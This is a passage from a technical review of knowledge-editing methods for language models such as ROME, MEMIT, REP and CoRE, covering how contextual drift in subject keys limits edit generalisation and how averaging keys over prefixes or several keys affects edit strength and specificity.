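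Models that read in both directions lack this guarantee. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* examines models in which the masks standing in for the unwritten answer come after the subject but can still influence its key. The editor therefore reads the key with the masks in place. Changing the length of the masked answer and the number of generation steps had little effect on success, which stayed between 82% and 86% in one model and 93% and 95% in another. Answers of several tokens were harder, because such a model fills them in gradually and the editor had prepared the edit only for the fully masked state.

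Text before the subject changes the key in both kinds of model. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this change in GPT-J. Using MQuAKE, a test set of questions that require a chain of facts, they compared the subject's key in 500 edit prompts with its key in a rephrased version of each. The average cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, probably because each attention layer mixes in more of the preceding words.

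ROME's success on rephrased questions fell over much the same range of layers. When the edited fact was the first in a two-step chain, success dropped from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. When it was the second, success dropped from 79.7% to 28.1%. He et al. suggest that the drifting keys are part of the cause. That is plausible, but an edit at layer 20 also leaves fewer layers to turn the new value into an answer. A cosine of 0.80 also doesn't mean that 80% of the edit carries over, because the update depends on whitened similarity.

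Writing the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20 raised success on rephrased questions to 97.5% and 91.6%. But the extra copies also reached many more of the wrong subjects, and the neighbourhood score on CounterFact fell to 17.0%, from 76.3% with an edit at layer 5 alone.

A key changes most abruptly when the subject has no text before it, as with the single-token subjects at the start of prompts that caused ROME's original code to break models. The corrected code avoids the damage, but Yang and colleagues, in their study of model collapse, found that it usually fails to produce the new fact on these prompts, because the editor wrote at one key and the test prompt produces another. When they put one of the editor's own random prefixes before the test prompt, success rose to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 91% on Llama-2-7b, although paraphrases still succeeded in only 17% to 33% of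 cases. A longer name seems to avoid the problem, because its last token always has another token before it. Benz and colleagues edited a fact about Sri Lanka, with the name at the start of the prompt, without any collapse.

### Earlier text also competes with the edit

An edit can fail after context is added to the prompt even when the key still matches. The model predicts the answer at the prompt's last token, which can attend directly to the added words. This route bypasses the edited layer's output at the subject.

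*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a test set that makes the two effects easier to tell apart. Before each CounterFact prompt, it adds a sentence that mentions the subject, the old object, the new object or something related to one of them. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one such sentence is about Magic Johnson. An edit counts as successful only if the model's continuation mentions the new object and not the old one.

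After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 90.9% with no added sentence. It fell to 86.4% after a sentence naming the subject and to 46.4% after one naming the old object, but rose to 93.6% after one naming the new object. A shifted key cannot easily explain that rise, since the edit should work best at the key where the editor wrote it. Results from the unedited model are a clearer sign of the second route, in which the added sentence affects the output independently of the edit. That model produced the new object in 1.3% of cases without context and in 40.1% when the preceding sentence had mentioned it.

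The content of the added text mattered more than its presence. In another test with shorter continuations, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after sentences about something related to the old object and 92.4% after random ones. Park and colleagues also found that the related words alone lowered success almost as much as the full sentences did. Their attention measurements support this account, because within the added text the last token attended most to these words far more often than chance would predict.

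The size of the loss depends on the set-up. In the *SUIT* paper's run on CHED, MEMIT scored 73.6% after context about the old object and 77.8% after context about the new one, a much smaller difference. But any test with relevant context mixes the effects of a weaker edit and a stronger rival answer, so unrelated context is a better test of the key itself.

### How similar two keys must be

The gain varies smoothly from text to text, but at some point the model's answer flips from Seattle to Paris. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) work out where that point lies.

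A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is its top prediction. Suppose that "Seattle" leads "Paris" by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit and that "Paris" should lead by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards. If the edit adds $m$ to Paris's relative score on its own prompt, then on another text it adds about $g(k')\,m$, and it succeeds there only if

$$g(k')\,m > \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

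For example, if Seattle leads Paris by 4 and the edit adds 10 times the gain in favour of Paris, the two cities tie at a gain of 0.4. A text with a gain of 0.5 then produces Paris, while one with a gain of 0.3 still produces Seattle.

Yan and colleagues state the condition for the undivided whitened similarity $\beta = k'^\top C^{-1}k_*$. For every text that means the same as the edit prompt, they require

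$$\beta \;\ge\; \beta_{\min} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V\|\;\|v^*\|}$$

and for every unrelated text

$$|\beta| \;\le\; \beta_{\max} = \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{\text{new}}\|\;\|W_V\|\;\|v^*\|}$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the output vectors the model uses to score the two answers, $w$ ranges over the output vectors of all tokens, and $W_V$ is the attention matrix that carries the edited value to the end of the prompt. The margin $\epsilon_3$ is how far the unrelated text's own answer leads the new object.

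The length of the value, $\|v^*\|$, is in the denominator of both bounds, so making $v^*$ longer lowers them by the same factor. The edit can then reach more distant rewordings, but the upper bound for unrelated texts becomes stricter. Yan and colleagues found that the values in Llama-2-7B were much longer after ROME edits than before. If equivalent texts have keys no closer to the edited one than unrelated texts do, no length can satisfy both conditions.

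The derivation assumes that the edited layer influences the answer through a single attention layer, ignores the other later layers, and sets the attention on the subject to its maximum of 1. Yan and colleagues defend this direct path as the most immediate one, which is reasonable for explaining the trade-off but not for calculating a threshold in a real model. The derivation also leaves out ROME's division by the edited key's similarity to itself, so the raw bounds have no fixed scale.

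Both bounds replace a product of vectors with the product of their lengths, which is the largest value it could have. Within the simplified model, an edit must therefore fail below $\beta_{\min}$, but it may also fail above it. An unrelated answer is safe below $\beta_{\max}$ and may also be safe above it if the change happens to point in a harmless direction, so high similarity between unrelated keys makes damage possible but not certain.

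### Measured gains and collisions

To test whether real keys can meet these conditions, Yan and colleagues read keys at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 CounterFact facts. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate ten other ways to name each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for Slovenia. They also shuffled the tokens of each name into ten random orders and, separately, put 512-token Wikipedia passages before the prompt. They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity to itself, so the results can be read as edit gains.

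Using other names or shuffling the tokens generally reduced the gain from 1 to below 0.4, and some keys were no more similar to the original than randomly chosen ones. With the long passages, the gain was between 0.2 and 0.9. Token order matters because ROME reads the key at the last token of the name. Shuffling "Space Needle" into "Needle Space" makes that token "Space", so the model computes the key from a different last word and different preceding text. Another name may or may not end in the same token as the original. In a plot of Slovenia's keys, some alternative names are close to the original and others are far away.

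The table shows these gains next to ROME's success on a separate set of 400 facts, where success means the new object is the model's top prediction.

| Change to the edit prompt | Edit gain | ROME's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100.0 |
| 512 unrelated tokens first | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8 |
| Another name for the subject | mostly below 0.4 | 61.0 |
| Subject's tokens shuffled | mostly below 0.4 | 13.0 |

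Success is surprisingly high given the gains. If most alternative names receive less than 40% of the change and the edit still works for 61% of them, many edits must need well under half of their full strength. This fits the long values that ROME writes. Success rates of 61% and 13% both occur with gains below 0.4, so this range is too coarse to predict how often an edit will work. The shuffled names test sensitivity more than knowledge, because a scrambled name has no clear meaning and users would rarely type one.

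Other models showed the same pattern. ROME's success rate with other names was 71.1% on Mistral-7B and 63.2% on Qwen2-7B, and after long contexts it was about 94% on both. On zsRE, Llama-2-7B did worse throughout, with 92.1% on the edit prompt, 68.2% after long contexts and 44.4% with other names.

For the upper bound, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for texts whose keys were close to those of CounterFact subjects, leaving out texts that contained the subject. The nearest match for Michael Jordan was a passage on career assists that ends in "Kobe", with a whitened similarity of 3,898.8. The BMW Z3 matched a rally report ending in "The Toyota Celica", with a similarity of 3,570.2. Some matches have less in common, such as the racing driver Pasquale Di Sabatino and an archbishop with a long Italian name.

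These collisions are harder to interpret than the gains because the scores are raw. Without Michael Jordan's score against himself for comparison, 3,898.8 could mean that the Kobe Bryant passage receives nearly all of an edit or only a small part of it. The matches are also the most extreme found in a very large search. In the same experiments, ROME left 96.1% of the related facts in the test unchanged, so collisions bad enough to change an answer seem to be uncommon among ordinary test questions. Still, the nearest unrelated keys often belong to subjects of the same kind, which are the most important to protect from an edit. Overlap between the model's features may limit how far any editor can separate these keys.

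### An adapter trained on many keys

Since a longer value cannot solve the problem, Yan and colleagues change the keys. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) adds a small network, or adapter, between the key and the edited matrix:

$$\hat{k} = f_{\text{gate}}(k)\, f_{\text{proj}}(k) + k$$

The projection $f_{\text{proj}}$ moves a key towards the edited one. The gate $f_{\text{gate}}$ gives each token a number, and the adapter acts only if that number passes a threshold of 0.9. Otherwise, the key goes through unchanged.

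The training data are keys for the same subject under other names, in other contexts and in reworded prompts. Training raises their whitened similarity to $k_*$, while a second loss term keeps $k_*$ in place. In early attempts, the adapter raised similarity by making the keys longer, which works because the gain is linear in the key. Yan and colleagues therefore rescale each key to unit length before measuring similarity. Each adapter trains for only ten steps, without the new fact, so any improvement must come from the address, not the value.

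For each fact, they trained on five of the ten variants of each kind and tested on the other five. The table gives ROME's success on Llama-2-7B in percent.

| Change to the edit prompt | Seen variants: ROME | ROME with REP | Unseen variants: ROME | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name | 61.0 | 88.0 | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled tokens | 13.0 | 59.9 | 13.7 | 28.7 |
| 512 unrelated tokens first | 89.8 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |

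The gains on seen variants are strong evidence that misplaced keys cause many of the failures, since the adapter changes only the keys. But for other names for a subject, it recovered about 69% of the lost success on variants in its training data and only 34% on new ones. With shuffled tokens, the figures were 54% and 17%. The adapter evidently learned something general about where a subject's keys lie from five examples of each kind, but much of what it learned applied only to those examples. The test was also fairly easy, because the unseen names came from the same GPT-4o-mini request as the seen ones.

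When the prompt was reworded instead of the subject, REP raised ROME's success rate only from 63.8% to 66.9%, although REP's training had included keys from reworded templates. The gate may often have failed to open, but more probably most of these failures arise after the key, in the value or the later layers. In that case, more samples for the key would help little.

The loss of specificity varied between models. On Llama-2-7B, the share of related facts that ROME left unchanged fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. On Qwen2-7B it fell further, from 95.6% to 91.0%, but the adapter also generalised much better to unseen variants, with 75.6% success on new names and 65.4% on new shuffles. For EMMET, another editor that Yan and colleagues combined with REP, the share on Qwen2-7B fell from 92.5% to 76.4%. An adapter that responds to more unfamiliar forms of a name may also respond to more keys that belong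 to other subjects. All these results are for one edit at a time. The extra network has to stay in the model because its gate cannot be merged into the edited matrix.

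## How many contexts should the key be averaged over?

ROME relies on averaging the subject's key over $N$ random prefixes, where $N$ is 20 or 50, whereas REP trains an adapter to move stray keys back towards the edited one. A short calculation suggests how much ROME's averaging helps and which failures would remain however large $N$ is.

### An estimate of the gain

Let $z = C^{-1/2}k$ be a whitened key, so that the whitened similarity of two keys is an ordinary dot product. Suppose that every reading for one subject is the sum of two parts,

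$$z_j = m + e_j$$

where the subject mean $m$ is the same in every context, and the context noise $e_j$ varies from text to text with an average of zero. Let $s = \|m\|^2$ be the whitened size of the mean and $t$ the average of $\|e_j\|^2$, the whitened size of the noise.

If the noise is independent from one prefix to the next, averaging $N$ readings shrinks its size from $t$ to $t/N$. The averaged key's similarity to itself is then about $s + t/N$. A new context has its own noise, unrelated to the editor's, so its similarity to the averaged key is $s$ on average. Dividing the second by the first gives the expected edit gain:

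$$\bar g \;\approx\; \frac{s}{s + t/N}$$

An edit made from a single activation sample depends partly on features of that context that don't appear in other texts. Averaging the key over several contexts removes those features and keeps what the contexts share.

This estimate is this report's own, and it is crude because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026), a paper about editing models that fill in masked words, contains a very similar result. For an edit at one key, with noise at right angles to the mean, it derives an expected gain of $1/(1+\beta^2)$, where $\beta^2$ is the size of the noise divided by that of the mean.

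| Noise relative to mean, $t/s$ | $N=1$ | $N=4$ | $N=10$ | $N=20$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The first few contexts bring most of the benefit. When the noise is as large as the mean ($t = s$), going from one context to ten raises the expected gain by 0.41, and going from ten to fifty adds only 0.07. To reach a gain of $G$, the editor needs about $N = (t/s)\,G/(1-G)$ contexts. For a gain of 0.9, that is 9 contexts if $t = s$ and 36 if $t = 4s$.

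The middle row is probably the most realistic. Yan and colleagues measured gains between 0.2 and 0.9 when long passages came before the prompt. If their edited key behaved like a single reading, a typical gain of 0.5 or 0.6 would put $t/s$ a little below 1.

An editor could also make up for a low gain by enlarging the whole update, but this would strengthen the edit on every other text too, as a longer value would. Guo and colleagues compare the squared expected gain on the fact's own questions with the mean squared gain on ordinary text. Rescaling leaves this ratio unchanged, and they show that a key pointing along the mean maximises it. In the notation above, the ratio is about $s^2/(s+t/N)$, so it improves with $N$ exactly as the gain does. Averaging over more contexts therefore allows the same reach with less damage elsewhere.

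### What a larger $N$ cannot repair

Even with a perfect estimate of $m$, the new text adds its own noise, so the gain on a single new text is $1 + (m\cdot e')/s$. This averages 1 but varies between texts. If the noise were spread evenly over all 6,400 dimensions of a key in GPT-2 XL, and $t = s$, the standard deviation of the gain would be about 0.01. Yan and colleagues measured a far wider range, so either real context noise lies largely in a few directions that matter to the edit, or long passages also shift the mean.

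Guo and colleagues give a lower bound on how often an edit succeeds despite this scatter. If the gain has mean 1 and variance $v$, and a text needs a gain of at least $\tau$, then the share of texts that reach it is at least

$$\frac{(1-\tau)^2}{v + (1-\tau)^2}$$

In the earlier example of Seattle and Paris, the model needed a gain of 0.4 on a text to answer "Paris". With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would do so in at least $0.36/0.40 = 90\%$ of new contexts. Averaging the key over more prefixes does not change that figure, because the variance comes from the texts on which people use the model.

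A shifted mean is more serious. If the new texts have a different mean, $m'$, the expected gain tends to $(m\cdot m')/s$ as $N$ grows. Suppose another name for the Space Needle has a mean of the same length, at a whitened cosine of 0.35 to the original. The average gain on that name cannot exceed 0.35, whether the key is averaged over 50 prefixes or 50,000, because every prefix comes before the original name.

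The averaged texts may also share something that other texts lack. The ROME paper's formula puts each prefix directly before the subject, but *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) puts it before the whole edit prompt, as do Park and colleagues for MEMIT. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the words "The mother tongue of" then come before the name in every averaged text, so averaging doesn't remove their effect. If this shared part has a quarter of the size of the subject mean and is at right angles to it, the gain on texts without those words cannot exceed $1/1.25 = 0.80$. An editor could avoid this by varying the wording of the prompt.

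Guo and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two sources of error. The sampling error falls as the number of contexts grows, while the error from choosing the wrong kind of context stays the same. However, the bound is very pessimistic as a guide to how many contexts to use. With $t = s$, no shift and 50 contexts, it guarantees a gain of only 0.26 at 90% confidence, whereas the expected gain from the estimate above is 0.98.

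### One reading against an average

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of averaging almost directly by making 5,000 separate CounterFact edits with each of three versions of ROME. The original code mixes an averaged key with a single key read from the edit prompt with no prefix. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and p-ROME uses the single key throughout. All figures are percentages, except the margin, which is in percentage points.

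| Model and version | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Paraphrase margin | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME (averaged key) | 99.7 | 99.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| p-ROME (single key) | 99.9 | 97.0 | 63.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, original code | 99.9 | 96.4 | 62.2 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME (averaged key) | 99.0 | 95.8 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| p-ROME (single key) | 99.7 | 88.7 | 46.6 | 76.3 |

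On both models, averaging removes more than 60% of the paraphrase failures that remain with a single key. The benefit is clearer in the margin than in the lenient score, and the margin rises by about 8 points on GPT-J and 13 on GPT-2 XL. The single key has slightly higher efficacy, as expected, because the efficacy test uses the same prompt from which p-ROME takes its key, so the gain on that prompt is exactly 1.

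These differences are small compared with the estimate. If the noise were as large as the mean, a single key would halve the expected gain, yet edits made with one key still pass 97% of GPT-J's paraphrase tests. Either the noise in these models is smaller than that, or the edits are strong enough that half their strength usually suffices. The long values that ROME writes make the second explanation plausible. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of $N$, since p-ROME's one context is the bare prompt, which is less typical than a prompt with a random prefix would be. Gupta and colleagues compared only these two settings, so their results can't show whether five prefixes would have done as well as the default.

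Averaging also helped less when they applied all 5,000 edits to one copy of GPT-J in succession. The averaged key scored 96.2% on paraphrases and the single key 94.1%, but their margins were nearly equal, at 55.0 and 55.2 points. The averaged key did better on neighbours, at 59.5% against 52.6%.

The original code is instructive because its mistake amounts to a rescaling. With $\bar k$ for the averaged key and $k^o$ for the bare one, it computes

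$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk^o)\;\bar k^\top C^{-1}}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k^o}$$

The original code's denominator is r-ROME's denominator times the edit gain of the bare prompt, so the code divides the update by that gain. If the bare prompt has a gain of 0.8, the update becomes 25% larger, which restores full strength on the bare prompt and strengthens the edit everywhere else. This would account for the original code's higher paraphrase margins and lower neighbourhood scores on both models.

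A gain close to zero leads to the model collapse described earlier. Yang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. The worst of these raised the model's perplexity from about 69 to 26,085. When the averaged key was used throughout, the highest perplexity on the same edits was 70.7. In a run of successive edits, one such edit is enough to ruin the model for all the others. The original code's paraphrase score after 5,000 edits to GPT-J was only 59.1%.

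The subjects that cause collapse are single tokens at the start of a prompt. When Yang and colleagues put random text before these subjects, their keys became similar to ordinary keys. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers insert a special marker at the start, but they also collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed it.

These subjects are also a clear example of a shifted mean. On their bare prompts, the corrected code succeeded in 5% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 31% on GPT-J. More random prefixes would only have given a more accurate estimate of a key that those prompts do not produce.

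### What short random prefixes leave out

ROME's prefixes are 2 to 10 tokens long, while real prompts often have far more text before the subject. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for MEMIT, which averages its keys over prefixes in the same way. They wrote 200 CounterFact facts into Llama-2-7B at once and put generated text of various lengths before the test prompts. An edit counted as successful if the new object was the model's top prediction. The success rate fell from 98.5% with no added text to 84.2% with 5 tokens, 80.4% with 10 and 77.4% with 50. In another run, it fell from 84.75% with 5 tokens to 66.50% with 200. Over the same range, the drop was smaller for DeepSeek-7B (94.2% to 82.25%) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 4 points).

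The 14-point drop at 5 tokens is the surprising one, because the test contexts were very like the ones in the edit's average. Dai and colleagues generated their test prefixes from opening words such as "The", "Therefore" and "You", and Park and colleagues list the same three words among MEMIT's own openings.

Batch size explains much of this. In batches of one or ten facts, MEMIT succeeded on every test with 5-token prefixes. With 1,000 facts, it succeeded 86.8% of the time without a prefix and 50.0% with 5-token prefixes. When MEMIT writes many facts into one matrix, each subject receives a mixture of all the intended changes, weighted by how similar the keys are. This can weaken the edit for a given fact, which makes it more likely to fail when a prefix shifts the key.

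Dai and colleagues call the problem misalignment, which arises when facts with similar keys need very different changes. The ten facts with the lowest misalignment still succeeded 90% of the time after 50 tokens, while the ten with the highest succeeded only 46% of the time after 5. The wording of a prompt can itself cause misalignment. Facts about twin cities follow templates such as "The twin city of", which makes the keys of different cities similar. When Dai and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into Llama-2-7B, MEMIT failed on nearly all facts of this kind.

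Their own editor, EAMET, averages keys over random prefixes as MEMIT does, but searches for values whose similarities to one another match those of the keys. With 200 tokens before the prompt, it lost at most 7% on any of the three models. EAMET also writes at earlier layers than MEMIT usually does, where the keys of different facts are less alike, so the values may not explain all of the improvement. Still, EAMET was much more robust to long prefixes without averaging over more or longer ones, so it is unlikely that MEMIT's losses came mainly from too few contexts.

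Park and colleagues criticise the content of the prefixes. They argue that text generated from a stock opening has little to do with the edited fact, so it doesn't expose the editor to the contexts that bring back the old answer. On their CHED test set, sentences built around common words linked to the old object lowered MEMIT's success on Llama-3-8B only from 90.9% to 88.0%. Rare linked words tend to be specific to that object and will almost never appear in a prefix that starts with "Therefore". Sentences built around them lowered success to 72.7%.

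Park and colleagues' editor, CoRE, therefore builds its prefixes from the subject, old object and new object of each edit. These prefixes produced a much wider spread of values than stock prefixes did. CoRE also adds a penalty to the search for the value, and Park and colleagues report that the editor succeeds more often than earlier ones when context precedes the prompt.

Editors can also improve on CHED without better-chosen prefixes. *SUIT* reports that MEMIT averaged 74.5% over the six kinds of context and AlphaEdit 91.0%. AlphaEdit's main innovation is to restrict the update to directions that stored facts do not use, which is unrelated to the choice of prefixes. SUIT's own method, which changes how the editor constructs keys and values, reached 93.7%.

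### Which contexts, and not only how many

Guo and colleagues' diffusion-model editor comes closest to a controlled test of whether the number or the kind of contexts matters more. In the two models they studied, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, words after the subject can change its key. They showed this in LLaDA by letting the subject's tokens in the first layer attend only to the words of the relation, such as "was born in", which preserved 84% of that layer's contribution to recalling the fact. The wording after the subject is therefore a major source of variation in these keys.

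The Multi-View Edit method derives 20 versions, or views, of one sentence. Eight have the sentence alone or after a short opening such as "According to records", and six add a phrase after the answer, such as "as documented". The other six mask 40% or 70% of the words of the relation, with three random patterns for each percentage. The editor averages the key over all the views and fits a single value to them, so it still writes only one association for this direction of the fact. The baseline does the same with only the 14 unmasked views.

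Guo and colleagues also ran a version with 14 views, in which the six masked views replaced six of the ordinary contexts, to separate the effect of the number of views from the effect of their kind. The table gives results for LLaDA-8B in percent. The second paraphrase column is from BAKE, a test set that also includes reversed questions. For that test, the editor also built views of the fact in reverse.

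| Views | Paraphrase, CounterFact | Neighbourhood, CounterFact | Paraphrase, BAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, contexts only | 53.7 | 57.1 | 65.5 |
| 14, contexts and masked relations | 66.9 | 71.1 | 82.2 |
| 20, contexts and masked relations | 67.9 | 73.7 | 84.6 |

Replacing six views raised the CounterFact paraphrase score by 13 points, and adding six more raised it by one point. The edits also preserved neighbouring facts better, so the higher paraphrase score did not come from edits activating more often.

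A second ablation supports the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues removed every context phrase but kept the masked relations, the paraphrase score was 38.2%. It rose to 49.4% with phrases before the sentence and to 67.9% with phrases on both sides. Judging by their list of templates, the version with phrases only before the sentence also appears to have had 14 views, yet it scored 17 points below the 14-view mixture in the table. Phrases after the answer evidently provided a benefit that adding more opening phrases could not. The corresponding scores on Dream-7B were 68.2%, 85.4% and 99.2%. Adding contexts slightly reduced specificity, lowering the neighbourhood score by about 2 points on LLaDA and 3 on Dream.

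Reversed questions are an extreme case of the wrong kind of context. They depend on a key at a different word, which no average over forward views can supply. In LLaDA, an edit made only from forward views had a gain of 0.08 on reversed questions and left the score at about 22%, where it was before the edit. Writing a second key at the new object raised the gain to 0.56 and the score to 42.0%, and using masked views in both directions raised them to 0.61 and 63.2%.

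It is uncertain how far this carries over to GPT-type models. In those models, masked relations and phrases after the answer would not change the subject's key. They could still improve the value, and the measurements suggest that the value accounts for much of the improvement in diffusion models too.

### How many prompts the value needs

ROME fits the value using the same prefixes as the key. The value also has to work whatever text follows the subject, but all of ROME's prompts end in the same edit prompt, so even with 20 prefixes, ROME fits the value to only one wording after the subject.

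Guo and colleagues measured the contributions of the key and the value separately on 1,000 BAKE edits to LLaDA-8B. For each paraphrase, they recorded the edit gain and the edit's effect on the output, defined as the log-probability of the new object minus that of the old one. Going from forward contexts alone to the full set of views barely changed the gain, from 0.609 to 0.624, but more than doubled the effect on the output, from 1.50 to 3.31. Because the gain was almost constant, they attribute the improvement to a better value.

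The gain is also too nearly constant for sampling noise to explain most of the missing gain under the estimate in $N$. If a gain of 0.609 reflected the noise of a single reading, $t/s$ would be 0.64, and averaging over 20 views should have raised the gain to 0.97. If it reflected an average over the baseline's 14 contexts, 20 views should still have raised it to 0.69. The measured gain was well below both, at 0.624, so most of the missing gain on these paraphrases must come from a shifted mean, which more contexts of the same kind would not reduce.

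Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found a similar pattern in instruction-following GPT-type models. They edited several facts about each subject using plain statements, then asked for those facts through instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge, the editor that finds one value for all of a subject's facts, answered 75.5% of these requests correctly and 52.8% of reworded ones. Yet the keys hardly differed across statements, questions and instructions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.92.

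Liu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing two distances. When the form of the prompt changes, the layer's output moves by an average of 26.1. The amount of random noise a value can absorb before the model loses the answer averages 23.3 for values shared by several facts and 92.9 for values that serve one fact. These figures suggest that instructions should be a problem mainly for edits that put several facts into one value, and that a single ROME-type edit should tolerate them easily. But the comparison is loose. In an edit at one key, a change in the key weakens or strengthens the intended change and never pushes the output in a random direction, so tolerance to random noise is not quite the right measure.

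Their remedy, RoSE, computes the value by averaging each fact's gradient over prompts in several linguistic forms before combining the facts about a subject. It also drops the covariance matrix from the update. RoSE raised success on Qwen2.5-7B to 86.7% for instructions and 63.8% for reworded instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised success from 75.1% to 87.3% for instructions and from 58.5% to 66.9% for reworded ones. Removing either change lowered both scores, so varied prompts for the value helped independently of dropping the covariance matrix. They helped much less with facts from long conversations, where RoSE's overall score for matching the right answer on Qwen2.5-7B was 21.9%, against 15.9% for MEMIT-Merge and 11.3% with no edit.

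Park and colleagues warn that the search for the value can overfit. After editing a model with MEMIT, they measured the layer's output for the same fact under different CHED sentences and found that the outputs were further apart than before the edit. They conclude that the value had adapted to individual contexts, and CoRE penalises such differences during the search. But the outputs would also spread apart with a perfect value if the contexts had different gains, so that one sentence received, for example, 90% of the change and another 50%. The measurement doesn't distinguish between these two causes, but the penalty makes sense for both because a smaller change to the output leaves less room for differences in gain.

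The value may lack exposure to partly completed answers. Multi-View Edit fits its value only to prompts with the whole answer masked, which is a handicap when the answer has several tokens. Guo and colleagues added views with part of the answer already in place, an idea from the earlier work on editing such models. They tested it on 2,272 QAEdit questions that LLaDA-8B had answered completely wrong before the edit. Fully correct answers rose from 17.6% to 35.0% on the edit prompts and from 12.6% to 26.7% on paraphrased questions. Both versions computed their keys in the same way. With the added views, more than half of the paraphrased questions still got a wholly wrong answer.

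## Is it better to write at several keys than at their average?

An editor could require the new output at the key reading from each prefix, instead of at the average of those readings. This would take almost no extra computation, because the editor already has the readings and the additional algebra involves only a 20-by-20 or 50-by-50 matrix. The more important concern is how much the extra requirements disturb the rest of the layer.

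### Satisfying several keys exactly

Gupta and colleagues derived the update for several keys as the basis of their editor EMMET. Let the columns of $K_E$ be the keys and the columns of $V_E$ the outputs the editor wants for them. The derivation follows ROME's, but with one equality constraint for each key, and the result is

$$\Delta = (V_E - WK_E)\,D^{-1}K_E^\top C^{-1}, \qquad D = K_E^\top C^{-1}K_E$$

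The matrix $D$ contains the whitened similarity between every pair of keys. An update written for one key also changes the output at similar keys, so adding up separate ROME edits would overshoot. The inverse of $D$ corrects for this overlap. With a single key, $D$ is ROME's denominator.

In the two-input layer from before, the mean squares over ordinary text are 4 and 1. Suppose the Space Needle's key is $(1, 1)$ in one context and $(1, 0)$ in another, and the output has to rise by 5 in both. An exact solution $(a, b)$ must satisfy $a + b = 5$ and $a = 5$, so the only one is $(5, 0)$. The disturbance in the table is $\Delta C\Delta^\top$, the average squared change in the output over ordinary text.

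| Where the editor writes | Weight change | Change at (1, 1) | Change at (1, 0) | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At (1, 1) only | (1, 4) | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| At the average, (1, 0.5) | (2.5, 5) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| At both keys exactly | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Adding a key can never reduce the disturbance, because any update that satisfies the longer list also satisfies the shorter one. For the same reason, when all the keys need the same change, the averaged edit never causes more disturbance than the exact solution. An update that adds 5 at every key also adds 5 at their mean. But an update that adds 5 at the mean may not add 5 at every key, and the averaged edit gives one context 50% too much and the other only half of what it should get.

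Fitting every key exactly can cause disturbance far out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose the second key is $(1, 0.9)$, almost a copy of the first. ROME's edit at $(1, 1)$ already raises the output at the second key by 4.6. Adding the missing 0.4 requires the exact solution, which is again $(5, 0)$, and this increases the disturbance from 20 to 100. An edit at the average of the two keys raises the output by 5.2 at the first key and 4.8 at the second, with a disturbance of about 22.

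With the original pair, however, the exact solution looks better if each context only needs to receive enough of the edit. Halving that solution to $(2.5, 0)$ gives 2.5 at both keys. The averaged edit gives its weaker key no more than 2.5, yet disturbs ordinary text twice as much (50 against 25). Separate keys are therefore worth using when the contexts differ substantially, but not when they are nearly identical.

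### When the two updates are the same

If every sample needs the same change in output, the exact update is itself an edit at a single key. That key is a weighted average of the samples:

$$k_{\text{exact}} = \sum_i w_i k_i, \qquad w = \frac{D^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top D^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The weights add up to 1 and make the edit's gain exactly 1 at every sample. ROME instead weights all samples equally. For the keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the weights are 0 and 1, so the exact solution matches a ROME edit at $(1, 0)$ alone.

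The weights are equal in the idealised case used earlier to estimate the benefit of averaging, where each whitened key is a shared mean plus context noise. If the noise vectors all have the same size and are at right angles to the mean and to one another, then $D = s\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + tI$. Every row of $D$ has the same sum, so every sample gets the same weight and writing at all $N$ keys produces exactly ROME's update. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so for random prefixes the two updates may differ very little. But real context noise seems to lie partly in a few shared directions, and some prefixes probably shift the key much further than others, so the weights would not be quite equal.

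All this assumes the same *change* to the layer's output at every key. If the edit must instead produce the same *output* $v^*$ at every key, the update also has to cancel the differences between the unedited outputs $Wk_i$, which vary with context, and its rank can rise from one to $N$. Cancelling these differences removes whatever the layer was contributing about the surrounding text, which later layers may need.

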